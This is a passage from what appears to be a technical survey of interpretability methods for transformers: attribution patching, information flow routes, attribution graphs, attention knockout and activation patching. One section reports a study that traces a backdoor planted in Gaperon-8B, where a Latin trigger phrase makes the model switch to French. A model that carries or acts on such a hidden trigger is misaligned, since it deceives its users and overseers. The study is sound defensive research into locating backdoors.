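AtP\* also reduces errors caused by cancellation between effects. If a state has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time ignoring the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that the two effects no longer always cancel.

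Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important states with far less computation than the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP\* did even better. In a test where the model names the country of a given city, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. No version is guaranteed to find every important state, so they also patched random groups of the low-scoring states to put a statistical upper bound on any effect they overlooked.

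Zhang and Wang (2026) conclude in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from how the whole network above the patched component responds. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as that neuron changes, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them much worse.

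They correct for that response by adding the second term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the state and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. One extra backward pass gives this term without computing all of H. If the change is large, they split it into several steps and correct each one. In the task with names, called indirect object identification, the model has to work out who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The following errors are for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects in the model.

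| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

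The correction works well for names in most models but barely works for facts. With enough steps, integrated gradients for a single head must equal the true effect of patching it, so an error of 41% after ten steps is surprising. Either ten steps are far too few for that task or something else is wrong.

Zhang and Wang say that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they address only the local nonlinearity. This seems right for the outputs of heads and neurons, where Zhang and Wang tested it. But they did not run AtP\* itself, which scores queries and keys separately. Queries and keys feed directly into the softmax, so a local fix should help most there, as Kramár and colleagues' results suggest.

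Their second-order term would not correct the estimate for the worked network, because the cap is a sharp corner with no curvature on either side. The one-step correction from the clean run still gives 0 for S. Five steps give −0.8, because two of them fall below the cap.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. The threshold is good enough for choosing which estimates to check with a real patch.

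Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that for one connection between two components of GPT-2, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line between the two runs. They therefore bend the path to avoid such stretches. The connections they select this way reproduce the model's behaviour up to 17.7% more faithfully than those from earlier gradient methods. The integral can be exact even when half of the path is flat, as for S in the worked network. But with only five sample points, some are wasted on flat stretches, which may explain the gain.

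### Information flow routes

Gradients give each state a score without showing how the states connect. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph of the connections from a single forward pass, with no gradients and no second input. Their method relies on the fact that every state in a transformer is a sum of vectors:

1. Start from the last state at the position that makes the prediction.
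2. Split that state into the vectors that the layer added up to form it. For attention, these are the old state and one message per head and source position, Aᵢⱼ · W_O · W_V · xⱼ. For an MLP, they are the old state and the MLP's output.
3. Score each vector z by its closeness to the sum y, which is max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0), where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Divide by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.
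4. Keep the connections that score above a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.04, and repeat from each state they lead to until reaching the input.

Unlike the norm-based correction to attention weights, this method covers all layers and partly accounts for direction. It also measures the contribution of the residual connection, which attention rollout assumes is always half.

At E in layer 2 of the worked network, the sum is 2:

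| Vector added up at E | Value | Closeness to 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's old state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message from B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message from S | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Message from M | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

M's value of 1 comes entirely from S, and S's value has not changed since the start. The graph therefore has two routes, S→E and S→M→E, with 0.5 each, and B is excluded at any threshold.

That is an accurate account of how E came to be 2, but it does not show that either route alone would have been enough for the output. If y were capped at 2 instead of 1, the model would need both routes to reach the cap, but the graph would be the same because the scores depend only on E and its parts. Ferrando and Voita point out that self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablation, cannot distort their results, since they ablate nothing. For the same reason, their results don't show what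 the model would do without a given route.

They compared their graphs with circuits that other researchers had found by patching GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, most of the heads in the graphs were also in the published circuit. A few other heads appeared in nearly every graph, and these were equally active on sentences with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. Patching leaves such heads out because it finds only what differs between the two inputs. The published circuit includes heads that attend to the previous token, but the graphs showed that the model relies on these for both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to the task.

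The second comparison used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a number above 32. The original patching study had used inputs ending in "01" as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the model uses the same heads on those inputs, understandably, because it still has to avoid "00". With "00" as the contrast, the heads that compare numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile. One could also say that a patching result is specific to the two inputs compared, and that "01" was a poor contrast for what the original researchers wanted to learn.

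Computing the graphs for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method. This speed allowed Ferrando and Voita to study ordinary text instead of a few templates. In Llama 2-7B, the most important heads in many layers took most of their information from the previous token, and others in the lower layers joined the pieces of a split word. Some heads mattered mainly for code, for languages other than English, or for arithmetic. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text. The state of the first full stop in a text passed almost unchanged through most layers, and the full stop functioned like the start-of-text token, a common attention sink, for later positions.

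These roles describe what the heads contributed, and Ferrando and Voita did not test them by removing heads from Llama 2. The score can also miss a contribution that changed the result. If a state of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, the 3 receives the full score and the −1 receives zero. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, object that the scores have no sign, so a head that suppresses a word looks like one that promotes it. They also object that the method traces only what heads copy, not why they attend to the positions they copy from.

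### Attribution graphs

Even an accurate graph of heads and positions doesn't show what information moved, because a state can hold many kinds of information at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this with attribution graphs, whose nodes are features. Features are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts. To find them, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using only a small number of active features at a time. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, has 30 million features.

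For a given text, they record the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalization steps and hold both constant. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the result matches the original model exactly on that text. Between one feature and the next, everything is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = (activity of s) × (how much a unit of s adds to the input of t, over all routes)

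and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Most edges are negligible. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute to a feature for outputting that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these features contribute to the output. The graph shows what information came from each position and how it was used at the last position, in far more detail than a graph of attention heads could.

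The graph matches the model only on the unmodified text. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature, the resulting changes in the two systems one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers therefore test important parts of a graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model. In the cases they describe, the effects usually had the expected direction.

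Holding attention constant leaves a larger gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, but this explains very little. The model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, and that influence, as in the "Ada Lovelace" example, runs entirely through the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

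### Explaining where heads attend

A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax, is a product of the destination's query and the source's key. If the state at each position is a sum of features, this product expands into a term for every pair of features, one from each position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these terms QK attributions. With 100 active features at each position, a score has 10,000 terms, but a few are often much larger than the rest. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to identify which heads' scores need explaining.

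For the "Aunt Sally" text, they found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", leaving what the heads copied unchanged, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests some of the other heads had been compensating.

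The model's answer to the multiple-choice question depended on a "correct answer" feature at the token positions of the right option. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. How the model computes the feature remains unclear because error terms hide the earlier steps.

In another case, the attention weights themselves carry the result. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one group of heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group that do so when they clash. The information these heads copy from "banana" contains little about whether the statement is true. The answer depends on which group attends, and replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries changed it from "Yes" to "No". A graph that treats attention as constant would show information moving from "banana" in both cases,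 but would not show the comparison.

However, QK attributions explain attention scores, while attention weights depend on how those scores compare across positions. Adding 3 to every position's score changes no weights. A feature that raises the score for "Sally" matters only if it raises that score more than it raises the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores for all positions but have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

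Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain the attention weight itself. They split the states that a head reads into signals. Each signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head is sensitive to. They rank the signals using integrated gradients of the attention weight, which accounts for both competition and saturation, and remove the highest-ranked signals in order until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the explanation, then repeat the procedure for the heads that produced them.

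*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced an earlier version, which used a linear substitute for the softmax. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, accounting for the softmax and defining the signals more narrowly cut the average graph from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. Most of what the linear version found was apparently unnecessary for the attention it was meant to explain. An automated test found a consistent meaning for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma. The graphs also differed between prompts. GPT-2 identified the right name in different ways depending on the names' order, so a graph averaged over many prompts could describe a mechanism that the model uses on none of them.

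Chen and colleagues trace credit back through queries and keys as well as values, again from one forward pass. Their method recovered the three known connections between groups of heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, and correctly identified whether each ran through a query, a key or a value. But some of its rules are conventions. For example, the versions that trace credit through queries, keys and values give each a third of the credit, regardless of its actual effect.

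Attention may also not divide neatly into heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained some features that could use a combination of heads and others that could use only one. Reconstructing a layer equally well required two to four times as many single-head features to be active at once, and those features were harder to interpret. Explaining one head at a time may therefore split a single computation of where to attend into many pieces.

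A different approach is to make attention simpler before explaining it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a model trained further so that its attention uses few connections. When this model maps "large" to its opposite, "small", five key-query pairs account for 80% of the attribution. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit, and it is unclear how much of the simple account applies to the original model.

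Many attribution graphs still do not explain what causes the attention weights. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, treats the weights as constants and leaves their causes to future work, as a "separate, harder problem".

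## Blocking attention between chosen positions

In attention knockout, researchers block attention from one position to another and rerun the model to see whether its answer changes. In "The keys that the man left on the table", for example, they could stop "table" from attending to "keys" and check whether the model still prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. Unlike an attribution graph, a knockout lets the model recompute everything above the blocked connection, including where later heads attend.

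### The procedure

1. Choose the target positions, which will lose access, the source positions, which they will no longer be able to read, and a window of consecutive layers.
2. In every head in those layers, set the score for each target-source pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax turns that score into a weight of 0 and rescales the target's other weights so that they still add up to 1.
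3. Run the model again and compute the relative change in the probability of its original answer, (p_blocked − p_original) / p_original.
4. Move the window up one layer and repeat, to see where in the stack the connection matters.

The causal mask already blocks later positions in this way, so a knockout only adds entries to the mask. Researchers usually restrict the test to prompts that the model answers correctly. For a model with 48 layers, the test takes 48 extra runs per prompt for each choice of targets and sources, far fewer than testing every head at every position would take.

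### How facts reach the last position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. Geva and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on 1,209 statements with a window of nine layers. They also tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers, on 1,199 statements with a window of five layers.

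Stopping the last position from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Stopping it from attending to the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

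Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token. In GPT-2, blocking attention to that token typically reduced the probability by 50–100%, while blocking attention to the rest of the subject usually did not reduce it. This makes sense because only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name. Geva and colleagues also found that the early MLPs add related facts to the state at that token, which may be why the last position attends to it so late.

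Part of the 60% drop probably had little to do with the subject. The subject often comes first, and blocking the first position reduced the probability whatever token was there, as one would expect of an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, but effect sizes from different studies are hard to compare without knowing whether the first position was open.

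### Other languages, other architectures and facts that change

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the experiment on three multilingual models, in languages including Spanish, Turkish, Russian and Arabic. Subject information again reached the last position late. In XGLM, the other words mattered most in the early layers but continued to matter through the final ones, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their effect peaked once early and once late, so their information did not clearly arrive before the subject's. The researchers concluded that they could not determine the path of the relation information from the knockout alone.

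*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual InformationFlow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention heads. Mamba carries information forward in a running state, but researchers can rewrite its computation as a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one. Setting an entry to zero blocks that connection. On 672 facts that all the tested models knew, blocking the subject reduced the answer's probability most in the later-middle layers, as in transformers. Blocking the relation words mattered in the very early layers of GPT-2 but only in the later layers of Mamba.

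The late arrival of the subject therefore looks fairly general, while the early arrival of the relation may be specific to certain models.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts whose answer depends on the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They blocked attention to the year in four models with about 8 billion parameters each. Blocking it from the subject in the early and middle layers hurt the prediction, as did blocking it from the last position in the middle and later layers. Blocking it from the relation words made little difference.

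Information from the year thus reaches the answer by two routes, one through "Ronaldo" and one direct. Niwa and colleagues found that their effects are additive and that most prompts use both. Blocking attention only from the last position would not have revealed the route through "Ronaldo".

### Routes around a blocked connection

The worked network also has two routes, and blocking either of them leaves the output unchanged:

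| Blocked connection | E's layer-2 weights on B, S and M | E | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| E reading S in layer 2 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 1.33 | 1 |
| E reading M in layer 2 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| E reading S and M in layer 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M reading S in layer 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| M reading S in layer 1 and E reading S in layer 2 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

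If a researcher tested only one connection at a time, every result would be zero, and it would look as if the output did not depend on S. In the second row, E can no longer read S, but it can still read M, which has already copied the information from S.

Real models often have such relays. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied models that answer questions about videos with sound. Stopping the last position from attending to the video and audio tokens had almost no effect on the answers, although the answers depended on those tokens. In the middle layers, the video and audio information moved to the question tokens, and in the later layers it moved from there to the last position.

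*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because punctuation and other tokens between the two already held copies of the question's content. The knockout therefore measured what the direct connection added beyond those copies, which is much less than the model's total dependence on the question.

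*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested how far information can travel this way by limiting models to the stored keys and values of the latest 512 tokens. Each text contained a secret code followed by unrelated filler, and at the end the model had to answer a question by picking the code from four candidates. In one set of tests, the code's keys and values had been dropped 32 to 256 tokens before the end, so no token in the question could attend to the code.

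Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta with 30 billion parameters, still chose correctly in 95.4% of those trials when the filler between the instructions and the code was shorter than the window. Mistral 7B was correct in 54.2%, and guessing would give 25%. The filler tokens must have carried the code forward even though it was unrelated to their own content. Other models were worse at this. In an easier test, where the code had only just become inaccessible to the last position, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 32%. The same knockout could therefore miss much more information flow in one model than in another.

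Stopping every later position from attending to the source in every layer blocks the indirect routes through intermediate positions. But this is close to deleting the source from the text, so it shows that the model needs the source but not how the information travels.

### Where the blocked attention goes

In the second row of the table, M contributes 4 × 0.333 × 1 = 1.33 to E, up from 1 before the knockout, although M itself has not changed. E's attention weight on S was 0.25, and when E can no longer attend to S, the softmax redistributes that weight between B and M. This increase in the remaining messages when one is blocked is the renormalisation artefact.

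The size of the artefact depends on the target's total attention weight a on the blocked positions, since every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − a). Blocking positions that received 1% of the attention makes the other messages only about 1% larger, while blocking positions that received 90% makes them ten times as large. Blocking an empty attention sink, such as B, can therefore do damage.

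An alternative is to set the weight to 0 after the softmax, or equivalently to set the value vector to 0 for that target. The other weights stay the same. In the worked network, blocking E from reading S in this way reduces E from 2 to 1, and this drop of 1 equals the size of the direct message. Blocking before the softmax reduces E by only 0.67. Neither version changes y, because of the cap. The disadvantage of blocking after the softmax is that the remaining weights add up to less than 1, which never happens in normal operation.

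*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the first token of a robot-control model. This token is an attention sink in many layers. Removing it before the softmax changed the robot's planned movements by a median of 0.036. Setting its value to 0 while leaving the attention weights unchanged changed them by 0.238, more than six times as much. Both versions remove the token's message, so the larger messages from other tokens apparently made up for most of the loss in the first version.

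The difference also affected the robot's performance on simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 107 of 250 attempts without intervention, 116 with the token removed before the softmax, and 140 with the token's value set to 0. Zheng and colleagues do not know why performance improved, and the result comes from a single trained model. Whether a researcher considered this token important would depend on the method they used.

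Descriptions of the method are often too loose to tell which version a study used. Fierro and colleagues, for instance, write that they set the attention scores to zero. They presumably meant the weights, because the softmax gives every finite score a positive weight, so a score of 0 before the softmax would not block attention. Without checking their code, we can't tell whether they rescaled the remaining weights.

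Mamba is a useful comparison because its table of connections has no softmax, so removing one entry doesn't enlarge the others. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token hurt GPT-2's performance considerably but had no comparable effect on Mamba's. That fits the view that the first-token effect comes from normalised attention rather than from any information the first token carries about the fact.

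### Which layers to block

Blocking attention in only one layer can miss a connection that matters. The source's state usually changes little from one layer to the next, so a target that cannot read it in layer 20 may get much the same information in layer 19 or 21. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the relation words had no significant effect when done one layer at a time, but had a clear effect over wider windows of layers.

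Wide windows give larger effects but show less precisely where the information moves. They can also disable much of a small model. Endy and colleagues blocked nine layers, which is 19% of the largest GPT-2 but 37.5% of the smallest Mamba. The small model seemed to behave differently from the larger ones until they narrowed the window. Fierro and colleagues scaled the window to about 18% of each model's layers, close to the proportions in the original study. This makes models easier to compare, though there is no particular reason to choose 18%.

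One can also block a connection from a chosen layer through the top layer, rather than in a moving window. This shows by which layer the target positions have received the information the output depends on. In the worked network, blocking all access to S from layer 1 up gives y = 0, but blocking it from layer 2 up leaves y at 1 because information from S has already reached M.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had planted a backdoor during training, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues set the phrase's stored keys and values to zero in some of the 32 layers, then compared the model's scores for French and English words.

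Blocking only the late layers had no effect. Extending the block downwards gradually weakened the preference for French until layer 17. Blocks that started at layer 0 eliminated the switch to French, no matter how many further layers they included. The researchers concluded that layers 0 and 17 are critical, and that the last position has collected the trigger information by about layer 17 and no longer needs access to the trigger.

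The role of layer 17 remains uncertain, because switching off that layer's attention output in other experiments did not reliably stop the model from changing language. The blocking method also complicates interpretation. A key of zero produces a score of 0 rather than minus infinity, so the trigger tokens can still take attention away from other tokens while contributing nothing themselves. How much they take depends on the other scores. A token with a zero key gets 2% of the attention when it competes with two tokens that both score 3, and 91% when they both score −3.

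### States the model never normally has

A knockout puts the model in states that do not occur in ordinary use. For example, later positions might be able to attend to the subject of a sentence in layers 1 to 20 and 30 to 48 but not in between. The later layers were not trained on such states, so part of a drop in performance may come from general disruption rather than the lack of specific information. Later layers may also compensate for the blocked information, which makes the drop smaller.

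Blocking a connection can even improve the answer. In two of the Mamba models, Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers. The probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, however low it had been, and they had no explanation. The increase would be hard to interpret as a measure of how much information that connection normally carries.

A good check is to block other connections of the same kind and see whether that does as much damage. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests heads that link a cultural identity to an associated item. It compares the effect of blocking the connection between the two with that of blocking the connection between the same item and an unrelated identity. If both had the same effect, the heads could hardly be specific to the association.

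In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star. They identified 16 heads that seemed to bring information from the word "star" to the colon where the answer begins. When they blocked those heads from attending from the colon to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases. When they did the same to 16 random heads from the same layers, it kept its answer in 99.8% of cases, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the drop.

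### Finding out what travelled

Even a drop that large doesn't show what information the heads were carrying. They could have carried the letter itself, the location of the right panel, or only the request to look for a star. Blocking the connection would remove any of these and damage the answer in the same way.

Geva and colleagues needed a different method to find out what the last position got from the subject. They translated the output of each attention layer into scores for words. In 68.2% of the statements, the final answer scored highest in at least one layer's output. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject, this fell to 30.2%. But when they scored the subject's own state the same way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The attention heads therefore seem to extract the answer from the many facts stored at the subject, instead of copying whatever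 is most prominent there.

The two peaks that Fierro and colleagues found are ambiguous for a similar reason. The words outside the subject indicate both which fact the model should supply and which language it should use. Blocking attention to them removes both kinds of information, so a peak could reflect either.

A connection can also be essential without carrying any content that appears in the answer. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, stopping "Lovelace" from reading the first "Ada" would spoil the prediction, even though the later head copies nothing from that "Ada". Knockouts detect this influence but cannot distinguish it from copying.

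To identify what the 16 heads carried, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the values the heads read instead of blocking them. The replacements came from a run with a different image and question. In 87.5% of cases, the model then gave the letter that appeared in the original image at the location of the other run's correct answer. The heads had therefore carried the location of a panel, and the model read the letter afterwards.

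## Swapping activations between runs: necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching generalizes Gandikota and colleagues' swap to any internal state in a model. The sentence about the keys could be paired with "The key that the man left on the table". If copying one state from the "keys" run into the "key" run makes the model assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", that state contains enough of the difference between the two words to change the verb.

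### How patching works

The standard version, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input ("The keys...") and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted input ("The key...") and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one state, such as the residual stream at "table" after layer 10, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

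A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the raw score for "are" minus the raw score for "is". Researchers often rescale it:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a grid of recoveries. For this sentence, we would expect high recoveries at "keys" in the lower layers and at "table" in the upper layers.

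Patching detects only differences between the two runs. The causal mask keeps all states before the first changed token identical, so *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches models that process images and text, leaves those positions out. In the worked network, B is 0 on both inputs, so patching it does nothing, although blocking E's attention to B in layer 2 would double E. But patching avoids the renormalisation artefact, because it doesn't force any attention weight to 0.

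### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Researchers can copy states in either direction. Denoising puts a clean state into the corrupted run, to test whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run, to test whether the behaviour needs the clean state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests are not mirror images. The worked network shows why, if we patch S and M after layer 1 and compare the original output with a different one, y = max(0, E − 1):

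| Run | E | y = min(1, E) | y = max(0, E − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with S or M set to 0 (noising) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with S or M set to 1 (denoising) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with both set to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the original output, restoring either S or M brings y back to 1, so each is sufficient. Corrupting only one of them leaves y at 1, so neither is necessary. With the other output, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. The same information reaches E in both cases, and only the last step of the computation differs.

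Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two cases to OR and AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third, the adder, which in the worked network would be y = E. Patching S or M then changes the output by 1 in either direction. They prove that noising finds all the parts of AND gates and adders but not of OR gates, while denoising finds all the parts of OR gates and adders but not of AND gates. Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundant routes. A search that leaves S corrupted before it tests M will find M necessary, and a search in the opposite order will pick S. First-order approximations find neither. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both tests and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an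 OR gate.

Both kinds of result support fairly narrow claims. If noising a state lowers the metric, keeping the metric high required that state to differ from its value on this corrupted input, given that everything else started out clean. If denoising a state raises the metric, the state is enough to make up the difference between these two inputs, but it may not be enough without what the inputs have in common and what the later layers still compute.

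Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted inputs are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Similarly, restoring E after layer 2 in the worked network always restores y, but this doesn't show how E got its value.

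### Confining the change to one route

A change to one state normally affects everything that reads it. Path patching changes the state for one chosen reader and leaves the original in place for all the others. To test the route S→M→E in the worked network, we run the clean input but let M read S as 0 in layer 1. M becomes 0, but E still reads S as 1 in layer 2, so E falls from 2 to 1. If instead only E reads S as 0, E also ends at 1. Each route therefore supplies half of E's value. Corrupting S for all its readers would reduce E to 0 without showing how much each route contributed.

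Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same when researchers patch whole components. Suppose head B reads from head A, and patching either one changes the output. B might be passing on A's information, or A might affect the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. Patching just the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

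The drawback of path patching is the number of tests. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and testing positions or queries, keys and values separately adds more. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with the residual stream, then patching smaller components, and finally paths. The extra work can be worthwhile. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads, they missed several important ones in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, and they concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

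### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

Several groups patched language models in 2020, and in 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced a version called causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They then restored the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers at a time and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. The recovery was largest in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token, and they proposed that the model recalls the fact there.

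Zhang and Nanda tested how much this depended on the noise. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they compared adding noise to a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with replacing it with another, such as "Colosseum". In the largest GPT-2, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak nearly disappeared when they swapped the subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the more concentrated result.

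One likely reason is that noise disrupts the model's processing as well as removing information. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the last position. On clean prompts, they gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads attended similarly to the new answer. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, giving them 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists.

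As with knockouts, wider windows of layers give larger effects. When three, five and ten layers were restored together, the highest recovery was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the recoveries from restoring the same layers one at a time. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, so the strong peak seen with windows may come from the combined effect of several layers.

### What the corrupted input tests

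Even with realistic inputs, the choice of corruption determines what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model represents the landmark, or with an Italian translation to find where it represents the language. They also suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what determines which fact the model recalls. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise describes the corrupted prompt as essentially defining the task. For multiple-choice questions, it uses one corruption that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

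The same model can therefore appear to use different components. Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three name movers, whether they swapped the name or added noise. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they detected all three with nearly every combination of method and metric.

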